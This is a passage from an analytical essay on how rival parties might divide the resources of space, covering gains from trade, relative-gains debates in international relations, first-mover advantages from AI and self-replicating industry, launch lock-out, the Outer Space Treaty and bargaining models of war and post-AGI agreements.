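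Differences in patience offer even larger gains. Suppose a region yields a steady benefit for a billion years, and one party discounts the future by 3 per cent a year while the other doesn't discount it at all. The first 500 years contain more than 99.9999 per cent of the region's value to the impatient party, but only one two-millionth of its value to the patient one. If the impatient party takes those years and the patient one takes the rest, each gets almost all the value it could have had alone.

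Parties may also differ in their attitudes to risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that even a very advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy. A party with diminishing returns would sell its claim to such a galaxy for less than a party with linear value would pay. Cautious parties could therefore take the nearby galaxies and sell their claims to those that might already be settled. Disagreement about the future, another common reason for trade, may become rarer among investors with superintelligent advisers.

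None of these trades requires goodwill, so a party can gain from them even if *w* is 0. Tomasik stresses that compromise is worthwhile with people whose goals one doesn't value, or even fears.

### Ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik's main example involves two groups whose ideals seem directly opposed. Deep ecologists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of wild animals. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means losing most wild habitats. The two groups are racing to build the first human-level general AI, which would let the winner impose its values on everything within reach. If each has an even chance of winning, and winning is worth 100 and losing 0, each can expect 50 from the race.

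The ecologists, however, may care more about the diversity of species than about the number of organisms, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik suggests that both sides might find this about 60 per cent as good as complete victory, so each would get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

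Both sides gain because each can satisfy its most important concerns first. Tomasik represents this with a curve on which the ecologists' payoff is 100 − *W*²/100, where *W* is the welfarists' payoff. The ecologists lose only 4 points when the welfarists go from 0 to 20, but 36 when the welfarists go from 80 to 100.

He also considers a race in which the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. They would then accept only a deal worth at least 80 points to them, and the welfarists would need at least 20. He chooses among the possible deals using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would expect without a deal.

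| Welfarists' payoff | Ecologists' payoff | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 34 | 88.4 | 14 | 8.4 | 118 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

The product is highest when the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88. The welfarists, as the weaker side, get much less than half because their alternative is a race they would probably lose. Tomasik accepts that such compromises favor the more powerful side, whatever people think is fair.

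The curve is only an illustration, and the size of the gain depends on its shape. If the ecologists valued every organism equally and the welfarists cared equally about every suffering animal, insects included, the curve would be a straight line and there would be no gain. Some ecologists would also reject the substitutes. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Ned Hettinger, who holds that respecting nature includes respecting painful killings. Tomasik also mentions that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was glad that there were real predators in his woods and would have been less satisfied with robots.

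### Why two linear views may gain little

Parties can gain from trade even if they value resources linearly. In another of Tomasik's examples, one party needs planets for the iron and carbon to make steel paperclips, while another needs stars for the energy to run simulations of happy minds. If each starts with half the planets and half the stars, and values its preferred resource three times as highly as the other, the paperclip maker can trade its stars for the other party's planets, raising both payoffs by 50 per cent.

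But Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains are especially unlikely between views that are linear in resources and don't discount the future. Such views value matter and energy about equally wherever they are and whenever someone uses them, so their holders have little reason to trade resources in one place or time for resources in another. They are also neutral about risk, so neither would give the other resources in exchange for safety. Even the trade of planets for stars might stop being worthwhile once both parties could turn any kind of matter into energy.

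The remaining option is hybrid uses, which may not score highly enough. A party that wants as much value as possible from each kilogram is likely to want one particular arrangement of matter. The arrangement that produces the most pleasure is unlikely to be the one that produces the most knowledge, and a mixture might be far from the best on both views. If *h* is below one half, the parties do better keeping their own shares. Tomasik notes in a footnote that two risk-neutral parties with mutually exclusive values gain nothing by agreeing on a split.

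If growth satisfies everyone's other wants first, the parties competing for distant galaxies may mostly be of this kind. They could still gain by avoiding waste and disaster, but not by finding a better way to use the resources they divide.

### Rank and spite

A party may also want its rival to have less. When both parties have *w* = −1, A's payoff is *x* − *y* and B's is *y* − *x*, which add up to zero whatever the total is. If the stock grows from 100 units to 1,000 and the parties split it evenly both times, both payoffs stay at 0. Because only the difference counts, the game is zero-sum even if some resources are unclaimed, the contest uses some up, or a disaster could destroy them all.

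Milder rivalry leaves some room for agreement. Suppose a deal would create new resources for two parties with *w* = −0.5. Each accepts if its own gain is more than half of its rival's, so both accept any division that gives each between a third and two thirds of the new resources. At *w* = −0.9, both accept only if each gets between 47 and 53 per cent. As *w* approaches −1, the range narrows to an even split, which leaves neither better off than before.

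Economists call something a positional good if its value to a person depends on how much of it others have. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone might want more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival has. If both rivals want this, growth cannot satisfy them both, since only one can have more.

Rivals for rank can still both gain by competing less if they also want anything else. Suppose each has 100 galaxies, and each galaxy it devotes to art adds 1 point to its lead over the other, while each galaxy it devotes to anything else is worth 0.01 points. Each does best by devoting all its galaxies to art, whatever the other does. But when both do this, neither leads and both score 0. If they agreed to make no art, they would still be level, and each would score 1 point from its other projects. Rivalry over rank is therefore pure conflict only if neither party wants anything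 else.

If *w* is below −1, the parties hate each other's success more than they value their own. If two parties have *w* = −2 and hold 50 units each, both have a payoff of −50, so both would prefer a disaster that destroyed everything. They share this interest, but others would oppose it. A party that strongly dislikes what others do is also open to extortion.

### Relative gains and security

A party without spite may still worry about a rival's gains, because the rival could use them to attack. International relations scholars have debated this problem, known as relative gains, since the 1980s. Realists, who see world politics as a struggle for security among states with no government above them, hold that states judge an agreement by who gains more. Their liberal critics reply that states mainly want to be better off, and that institutions can help them cooperate. Teaching material from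 the Open University applies the realist view to China and the United States, which might each pass up economic growth if the other would gain more from it.

Two states find it harder to cooperate when they care about relative gains. Suppose the two parties in the earlier sharing game play it repeatedly, and neither shares again once the other has grabbed. If they care only about their own units, sharing can last as long as each round has at least a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another. At *w* = −0.5, the chance must be at least 82 per cent. At *w* = −1, sharing cannot last unless the game is certain to go on for ever.

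Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that concerns about relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less when there are more than two states or when the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game in which each side does better by grabbing no matter what the other does. In the railway game where Holmes and Moriarty both want to meet, for example, both meetings remain equilibria until *w* falls below −0.5.

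The effect is weaker still with more than two competitors, since two states that cooperate both gain on everyone else. Suppose each state's payoff is its own holdings minus the average of the others', and two of them make a deal that gives each 10 units. With only two states, neither payoff changes. With three, each partner's payoff rises by 5, and with ten, by about 8.9. Snidal concludes that relative gains cannot support the realists' general case against cooperation, although they may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate.

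The political scientist Robert Powell objected that both sides had assumed different preferences instead of explaining different behaviour, according to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by another political scientist. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors, and explain its behaviour by its circumstances. Powell similarly treated concern for relative gains as an effect of how secure a state is. In his 1991 model, states care only about their own welfare. Cooperation still collapses when a state would lose so little by fighting that it could turn a relative gain into a successful attack, and it becomes possible when the use of force is no longer at issue.

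A small calculation shows how danger can imitate spite. Suppose two equal parties want only resources for themselves but expect to fight for everything later, and the odds of winning equal the ratio of their resources raised to the power *m*. For small changes in what they hold, each then behaves as if *w* were

−(*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1)

If *m* is 1, twice the resources give a party two-to-one odds of winning, and *w* is 0 because an extra unit for the rival lowers the party's chance of winning but adds to what it would win, and the two effects cancel. If *m* is 3, twice the resources give eight-to-one odds, and each party behaves as if *w* were −0.5. If *m* is 9, each behaves as if *w* were −0.8. The more decisive a small lead is, the closer peaceful parties come to pure rivalry. If neither party would ever find a fight worth starting, *w* is again 0.

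In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that worries about relative gains can block a mutually beneficial deal only if the states cannot commit not to use a relative gain to extract more later, and cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves their present balance of power. He complains that realists had not explained why states couldn't find such a division. He suggests that hard bargaining over the terms might prevent it, or that very cautious states might not know in advance which of them would gain more.

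The threat of retaliation may not solve the problem, because a state that has fallen behind may no longer be able to retaliate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* goes further and rejects the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model for any conflict in which one side can eliminate the other. Where the model is reasonable, delay may be the problem. Ebina (2022), in a Japanese paper on relative gains, models governments that choose negotiators and renegotiate repeatedly. However much the governments care about relative gains, they can eventually reach an outcome that no change would improve for both. But when they care a lot, progress is slow and they have little incentive to keep renegotiating.

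The 2024 essay also argues that dividing any good produces only relative gains, since more for one side is less for the other. It describes the 1993 border agreement between China and India as a relative loss for India, which accepted a line that China had largely imposed in 1962. On this view, any goodwill that followed was a separate benefit. The agreement was zero-sum in land, but a government deciding whether to sign has to consider that benefit too.

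It can also be hard to tell from a party's behaviour whether it minds its rival's gains, because a party that refuses every offer may only be holding out for better terms. In the 1950s, most American officials seemed to prefer an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with the Soviet Union. Fearon thinks President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were holding out in this way. Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return.

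In space, the security motive is stronger the more easily one party could use its resources against another. If Sandberg is right that nobody can profitably seize a settled star, a rival's distant galaxies are no threat. The expansion of the universe eventually carries separate groups of galaxies out of each other's reach, after which their inhabitants can't attack each other. Relative gains matter most at the beginning, while the competitors still share one solar system and a lead in industry could let one of them disarm the others or stop them from launching.

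## Whether the first to expand takes everything

If an industrial lead lets one party disarm its rivals or stop them from launching, the parties may never divide the resources of space. A lead large enough for one party to take control of all the resources at stake is called a decisive strategic advantage. If such a lead is possible, parties that compete without an agreement are gambling for all of those resources; otherwise, each can expect a share that roughly matches its strength.

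Suppose A has 55 per cent of the world's industry, B has 45 per cent, and they compete for 100 units of resources. If each gets a share in proportion to its industry, A gets 55 and B gets 45. If one of them will take everything, with 55 to 45 odds in A's favour, their average holdings are the same, so parties that value resources linearly are indifferent between the two cases. But if value rises with the square root of resources, the gamble is worth only about 30 guaranteed units to A and 20 to B, so both would prefer any division that gives A between about 30 and 80 units. When one party will take everything, cautious parties therefore have more reason to agree on a division in advance, and any party without an agreement has more reason to get ahead.

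### How a head start compounds

Machines that can build more machines from local materials increase exponentially. If two parties start with the same equipment and double it at the same rate, the one that starts first stays ahead by a constant factor, which doubles for each doubling it completes before the other starts. A one-year lead gives it twice as much industry if doubling takes a year, and about 4,000 times as much if doubling takes a month. If both keep growing until they run out of material, a lead of one doubling gives the first mover two thirds of the material, and a lead of five doublings gives it 97 per cent.

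A three-stage model of competition for the long-term future applies this reasoning to Earth, the Solar System and the galaxy in turn. One party might first gain control of Earth through superior AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the parties compete for the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If several parties end up sharing that energy, the contest moves to other stars. The model's author guesses that the first stage will settle about 70 per cent of what matters for the long-term future and the second about 30 per cent, with almost nothing left for the third.

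In this model, the Sun comes before the stars because its energy helps a party reach them. Suppose one party sends a craft straight to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, while another stays at home and builds a swarm. The craft would have trouble getting there in much less than a century. If it relied on lasers near Earth to speed up and slow down, the other party could interfere with the beams, and the craft might fly past its destination. Meanwhile, the party with the swarm could be launching probes to thousands of stars.

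The estimates of how much of an advantage a head start gives in the second stage draw on a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg for dismantling the planet Mercury. Mining takes 31 years in that plan, but 99 per cent of the material comes out in the last four. In one projection, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years. If mining grew steadily by a factor of 100 in four years, it would double about every seven months, and a head start of less than a year and a half would produce that gap.

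Catching up gets expensive quickly. In the same model, the first mover's collecting area is about 80 times its original size after four years. If the first mover began with $500 million of equipment, a rival starting four years later would need $40 billion to match it, assuming it paid the same prices. A great power could find that much money, though it might not be able to build and launch the equipment in time. A lead stops multiplying when growth slows, as it does in this model. The area triples each year at first but doesn't quite double in the fifth year, when it reaches about 150 times its original size.

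A fivefold advantage in energy does not give the first mover control either. The model assumes that the parties compete peacefully while they build, and the first mover would still have to use its energy to destroy the second mover's swarm or crowd it out. It could shade its rival's collectors by building closer to the Sun, but the rival could then move closer still, until the collectors became too hot to work.

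Critics of the model doubt that anyone would get such a head start. A country that could build self-replicating factories in space could presumably build them on Earth too, and so could its main rivals. If they knew that a year could be decisive, they would all expand as fast as possible. The model's author gives only about a 20 per cent chance that a builder could hide a swarm by posing as an asteroid miner, and even then not for long. One critic considers even that unrealistic, because most of the necessary technology doesn't exist and a programme bigger than Apollo would be hard to conceal.

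The timescale is also very uncertain. The author expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years, but calls this a subjective opinion. Another critic points out that a colony of a billion kilograms would have to grow about 100 trillion times to use all of Mercury, which takes 46 or 47 doublings. This would take less than four years if the colony doubled every month, but nearly half a century if it doubled every year.

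### Outgrowing everyone else on Earth

The contest may never reach the second stage if one country pulls far enough ahead on Earth. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI might do so without attacking anyone. His argument requires growth that speeds up. If every country grows exponentially at the same rate, a country with 60 per cent of world output keeps that share. But if machines can do all the work, countries can use their output to build more machines, which produce more output, and a bigger economy may then grow at a faster rate.

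Davidson illustrates this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The table applies the formula to two economies that neither trade nor copy each other's technology.

| Growth of the larger economy | Its share if it starts with 60% | Its share if it starts with 51% |
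|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 51% |
| 10-fold | 86% | 58% |
| 100-fold | 98% | 84% |
| 1,000-fold | 99.8% | 98% |

Even a lead of two percentage points becomes near-total dominance, but only after enormous growth. The larger economy must grow that much before it hits the limits of technology or its rival finds a way to catch up.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share to about 70 per cent, if the country gained as much on its competitors as Britain did during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already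 produce more than half of world output.

The leader would also have to keep its technology to itself. Copying an invention is easier than making it, as Japan and China showed when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Davidson considers copying the most serious objection. Rivals could take robots apart, hack into laboratories or train their own AI systems on answers from the leader's systems. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are there. He concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

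A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to become much easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because no human would hold the important knowledge and no human spy could join the team. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless they attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. RAND, an American research institute, notes that people on both sides of this debate often rely on intuition, because they have no shared way to tell a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself.

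Members of a winning bloc would also have reason to worry. If 51 of 100 equal parties can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Parties that foresee this might prefer that no bloc forms. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government can stop its regions from breaking away.

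He thinks it is less likely, but still plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and more physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion everyone else has. If it started with $1 trillion and kept its monopoly for nine months, doubling its capital every month would give it $512 trillion. If doubling took a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion.

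Space matters to Davidson's argument mainly because it could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. Suppose better technology temporarily gives one country 90 per cent of world output. If everyone stays on Earth, its rivals will catch up once there is little left to invent. But if the country claims 90 per cent of the Solar System while it is ahead, its rivals can copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than 60 per cent of the Solar System. He also leaves out military force, which threatened rivals might well use.

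### Control of launches

A leader could try to make its lead decisive by preventing others from launching, since every space industry has to begin with launches from Earth. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast episode released in November, discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. SpaceX already carried 84 per cent of the mass going into orbit as of July 2025, according to Contrary Research's *Breaking down the orbital launch market*.

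Foust (2026) reports in *Rolling their own* that in November 2026 SpaceX caught Starship's upper stage at the launch site for the first time, but had yet to fly one twice. SpaceX is also phasing out its older Falcon 9, and many satellite operators fear that it will keep most Starship flights for itself. Two of them have responded by announcing their own rockets, so the launch shortage is already attracting new competitors.

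In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) examine two ways of using such a lead. In a soft lock-out, the leader occupies the best orbits and lunar sites first. This would raise a rival's costs by an estimated $49–73 billion, or 5 to 7 per cent of a trillion-dollar programme, which is far too little to keep a determined state out.

In a hard lock-out, the leader uses interceptors in orbit to shoot down other countries' rockets as they take off. Stone and colleagues estimate that a system aimed at today's launch sites would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, and $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford this, and is already planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system with similar abilities and cost.

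A party able to build the system might not benefit from using it. RAND points out that the party has to compare any first-mover advantage with what it could expect if it waited, which depends on how its adversary would respond. Rivals could launch more rockets than the interceptors can stop, destroy the interceptors or threaten war on Earth. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

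A surprise attack in space might not be decisive either. The United States disclosed in September 2026 that it has weapons in orbit. In *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) argue that strategists should prepare for a war of attrition, in which the side whose industry can keep launching replacements has the advantage. Such a war would still favour the leader in launches, but it would give the other side time to respond.

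Stone and colleagues put the chance that a lock-out produces a decisive strategic advantage at about 5 per cent. They give about 85 per cent to a big lead from which a well-resourced rival could still recover, and about 10 per cent to a balance of power in space that reflects the one on Earth. These estimates suggest that a race for space is more likely to end in an unequal division than in total control, although a 5 per cent risk of losing everything would still frighten most governments. All three figures are judgements about technology that nobody has built.

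### What distance does to a lead

Taking a settled star system by force may be much harder than getting there first. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its weapons need at least another century to arrive. It then waits a further century to learn whether they worked. In that time the defender can rebuild, or surround itself with debris that absorbs the first shots and gives warning of the rest. One guess, from the paper that presents the three-stage model, is that a defender needs only a fifth as much energy as its attacker, and perhaps a twentieth. But new settlements lack these advantages, and a party with many stars could direct all its weapons at a single system.

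Strong defences protect whatever the first mover has already settled, which makes arriving early more valuable. But they also protect a rival that has settled even a few stars, so a first mover with a large share can't easily take the rest.

Two civilisations that begin far apart can each end up with a large region even if neither has defences. Olson calculates where the border between them would lie if both expanded at the same speed in every direction and each galaxy belonged to whoever reached it first. He measures distances in comoving coordinates, which stretch with space.

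Suppose the two homes are a distance *d* apart, and the first civilisation has already expanded by a distance *h* when the second sets off. Both reach the border at the same moment, so every point on it is farther from the first home than from the second by *h*. These points form a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the later starter. On the straight line between the two homes, the border is (*d* − *h*)/2 from the second home. If both start together, *h* is 0, the border is a plane halfway between the homes, and the civilisations get equal volumes.

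Olson is most interested in a civilisation that sets off when it first sees another one expanding. If their homes are a distance *d* apart and both expand at a fraction *v* of light speed, the first has covered *vd* by the time the second sees it, so the border between them is only *d*(1 − *v*)/2 from the second's home. At 90 per cent of light speed and a distance of 3 billion light-years, that is 150 million light-years. The table applies his formulas to the same distance and compares the volume the second civilisation gets with the volume it would have had without a rival. The last column converts the volume it gets into galaxies, using Ord's estimate of their density.

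| Speed as a fraction of light speed | Volume if both start together | Volume if the second starts on seeing the first | Galaxies for the late starter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72% | 55% | 0.27 billion |
| 0.6 | 61% | 27% | 1.1 billion |
| 0.75 | 59% | 16% | 1.3 billion |
| 0.9 | 57% | 6% | 0.85 billion |
| 0.99 | 57% | 0.6% | 0.11 billion |

Faster travel helps the late starter only up to about three quarters of light speed. Beyond that, the first civilisation's border follows so closely behind its light that the late starter loses more territory to its rival than it gains by going faster. The distance between the two matters surprisingly little. If we saw a rival just outside our own supercluster, we would have about half as much space left as if we saw one 8 billion light-years away, the greatest plausible distance. Two visible rivals would be worse, and could enclose a late starter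 on every side.

Olson's geometry is much less reassuring for rivals who share a solar system. Their homes are at most light-hours apart, so a party that launches a day earlier at the same speed is ahead in every direction and can reach every galaxy first, leaving the follower only those it doesn't aim for. The finite reach that protects Shulman's Eudaimonians from slightly faster Locusts doesn't help the follower, which never catches up if it travels no faster than the leader.

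The follower's best chance is to build faster probes. If the leader launches at 90 per cent of light speed and the follower launches a year later at 91 per cent, the follower overtakes after about 82 light-years. With a ten-year delay, it overtakes after about 820 light-years, which is still tiny compared with the Galaxy. Launching first is therefore decisive only if the leader's probes already travel at the highest practical speed, or if the leader can keep improving them as fast as its rivals do or prevent later launches.

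### What the law allows

The main legal limit on a first mover is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major spacefaring states have joined. It forbids any state to appropriate outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. All states are free to explore and use space, but they must authorise and supervise what their companies do there, so a government can't avoid the treaty by acting through a private firm. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional interceptors.

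The treaty doesn't settle who owns material that someone has dug up. The United States allows its citizens to own and sell what they extract from an asteroid, though not to claim the asteroid itself. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and dozens of other countries have agreed to, state that extraction isn't inherently national appropriation. Critics reply that taking resources for oneself is the appropriation by use that the treaty forbids. The difference between owning an asteroid and owning what comes out of it matters little if a company mines the whole asteroid.

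The treaty also does not limit how much sunlight a party may collect. Space agencies have brought back asteroid samples and put solar-powered craft in orbit around the Sun, so most steps towards a Dyson swarm have a precedent that few states objected to. A party could occupy most useful orbits without claiming to own any of them. Other states could object that this denies them the free access the treaty promises, but no international body has the power to remove the collectors.

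These rules reward whoever gets there first, because nobody can claim a place in advance but anyone may use it. Rivals who want to avoid a race would have to agree on shares before any of them has a commanding lead. The existing rules may not last, since a state can leave the treaty on one year's notice.

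## Agreements to share, and threats

Rivals can both gain from agreeing on shares only if the game is not zero-sum. Promises and threats were useless to Holmes and Moriarty because their pursuit game was zero-sum. In a mixed-motive game, a party can offer something the other side wants, such as dividing the resources without a fight, or threaten something both would rather avoid.

Schelling distinguishes threats from warnings. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would probably prefer not to when the moment came. Promises are similar, since they matter most when the party making them would later gain by cheating. Both work only if a party can bind itself in advance, so having fewer choices can be an advantage. Schelling gives the example of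 companies' legal right to be sued, without which they could not make promises that lenders would trust.

### The bargaining range

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why rational states ever fight, since a war uses up resources that they could have divided. Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 1. In a war, A would win all of it with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A can then expect *p* − *a* from war and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. If both value the prize linearly, both prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share between

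*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In the earlier fight over 100 units, where the odds are even and each side uses up 10 units by fighting, the range runs from 40 to 60 per cent of the prize. Risk aversion widens it.

The bargaining range depends on how large the losses from war are relative to the prize. For a party that values resources linearly, losing half the solar system in a war would be a loss of less than one part in 10²² of what it could win from the reachable universe, so its bargaining range would be extremely narrow. Such a party has a strong reason to avoid war only if the war could spoil the settlement of space, for example by causing human extinction.

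The range can also disappear if the parties disagree about the odds. With costs of 10 per cent each, no division satisfies both if each side thinks it has more than a 60 per cent chance of winning. Fearon argues that such disagreements need explaining, because states could in principle tell each other what they know. But each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and sometimes to hide it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about the quality of its own army. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. A party with a secret lead in rocketry or AI would face the same problem.

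Another possible cause of war is a prize that the parties can't divide, such as a throne. Fearon doubts that this explains much, because states can pay each other, trade one issue for another or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisibility is never the underlying cause, because a lottery with the same odds as a war would spare both sides the damage of fighting. But the loser of the lottery might fight anyway, so the underlying problem is that the parties can't commit themselves to the result.

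### A deal before the race is decided

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) models a deal between the United States and China, made while neither knows which will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Each controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. With a deal, they will divide the 10,000 units. Both value resources logarithmically.

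On this scale, winning has a payoff of 4 (the base-10 logarithm of 10,000) and losing has a payoff of 0. At even odds the expected payoff is 2, which is also the payoff from 100 guaranteed units. So each state would accept anything over 100 units rather than gamble. Together they need only 200, which leaves 9,800 units to bargain over. An even split would give each state 5,000 units, or 50 times what the gamble is worth to it.

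If A wins with probability *p*, its certainty equivalent is 10^(4*p*) units and B's is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). The surplus is 10,000 units minus both certainty equivalents.

| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Even a party with a 90 per cent chance of winning would be better off with half of everything. Both sides prefer an even split to the race as long as A's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range, some deal still suits both, but it has to favour the leader more as the leader's chance rises.

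The whole surplus comes from caution. If both states valued resources linearly, their certainty equivalents would add up to 10,001 units at any odds, the same total that the winner and loser would hold without a deal. With no surplus to divide, they would have no reason to bargain unless the race itself used up resources or was dangerous. If only B were cautious, they would still have about 4,900 units to bargain over at even odds. A could get most of that by holding out, because B has far more to fear if they fail to agree.

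The surplus also depends on how badly the loser would do. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the gamble would be worth about 1,000 units to each side at even odds, and the surplus would fall to about 8,000. States therefore have less reason to make a deal if they expect the winner to gain a big lead rather than total control.

### What waiting costs

Forethought proves that the expected surplus shrinks as the parties learn more about who will win. Today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, because parties who expected to revise it upwards would already have done so. The graph of the surplus against *p* is a hump that bends downwards everywhere, so the average surplus at two different probabilities is lower than the surplus at their average. News that could move the odds either way therefore lowers the expected surplus.

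For example, suppose A has an 80 per cent chance today and tomorrow's news is equally likely to move it to 70 or 90 per cent. The surplus is 8,409 units today. Tomorrow it will either rise to 9,353 or fall to 6,016, an average of 7,685.

These figures exaggerate the loss from a short delay, because the parties would still have all 10,000 units to divide tomorrow. Suppose they split the surplus evenly whenever they make a deal. A gets 5,789 units if they settle today, and either 5,308 or 6,989 if they wait, for an average of 6,148. So A, the leader, has a reason to wait, as Forethought acknowledges, and B must offer better terms to settle now. Because both sides dislike risk, any deal today that gives A between 6,091 and 6,241 units is better for both than waiting, but that range is only about 150 units wide. A delay does much more harm if one side might secure its advantage before they agree.

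Early deals can also insure against uncertainty about the total. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie values resources linearly and Bob values them logarithmically. They will each own half of a total that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the total is large, and Annie agrees to give him 8 if it is small. Her average holding rises from 55 units to 66. His falls from 55 to 44, but he values his new gamble as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

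Even two parties with linear value can gain from trade if resources would matter more to one of them in some circumstances. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain moral view is correct, and that each unit would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben values resources equally either way, and each starts with 50 units. Ben promises Ava all his units if the view is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. Her expected payoff rises from 545 to 1,040 and his from 50 to 50.4. This is an exception to the rule that linear views have little to trade, but Ava can at most double her holdings by trading with one equally rich partner. Even in a large market, she can't multiply her expected impact by more than ten, because she is betting on an outcome with a one in ten chance.

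### Why the leader would break the deal

A state that pulls far enough ahead after agreeing to an even split will want to break the agreement. In Forethought's model, a state with a 99 per cent chance of winning values the race at 9,120 units, while the split gives it 5,000. Neither side gains by breaking the split until its chance of winning passes about 92 per cent. If states value resources linearly and breaking the split carries no penalty, one side gains by breaking it as soon as the odds shift in either direction.

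A state that expects to fall behind may then attack while it still can. Powell shows that peace can break down when power shifts too fast for any credible promise to make up for it. Suppose two patient states, A and B, share a steady flow of benefits, which they value in proportion to its size. A war would permanently destroy 10 per cent of the flow, and each state has an even chance of winning today. B can expect 45 per cent of the original flow if it fights now. If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 70 per cent, A will soon be able to insist on 63 per cent of the flow, leaving B with 37 per cent. A would promise B more than that to avoid a war, but once A was stronger it would have no reason to keep its promise. In this example, B attacks if it expects a shift of more than about 11 percentage points.

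Fearon points out that a declining state may go to war because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. This fear was one reason German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914, when they expected Russia to keep growing stronger. Such a war can happen even if both sides judge each other's strength and intentions correctly. A rising state may even do best to give away some of its new strength, since that could be the only convincing way to promise restraint.

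Surprise attacks also make agreements harder to keep. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back, which rules out retaliation. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the disputed resources by fighting, no division is safe when whichever side strikes first has more than a 60 per cent chance of winning.

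In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two obstacles. Penalties that would deter a state today might seem trivial once it had a decisive advantage. Its intentions could also change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones. An aggressive government could therefore act with restraint until it had the advantage and then break its word.

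Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals doubt that anyone can gain such an advantage, or expect to catch up. A promise then only has to be fairly convincing and last until the situation changes. In space, the situation could change once each party has settled enough stars to be safe, if Sandberg is right that nobody could profitably seize them.

### Ways to hold a deal together

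Courts can enforce a contract between companies, but no higher power can enforce one between great powers. Forethought considers four substitutes.

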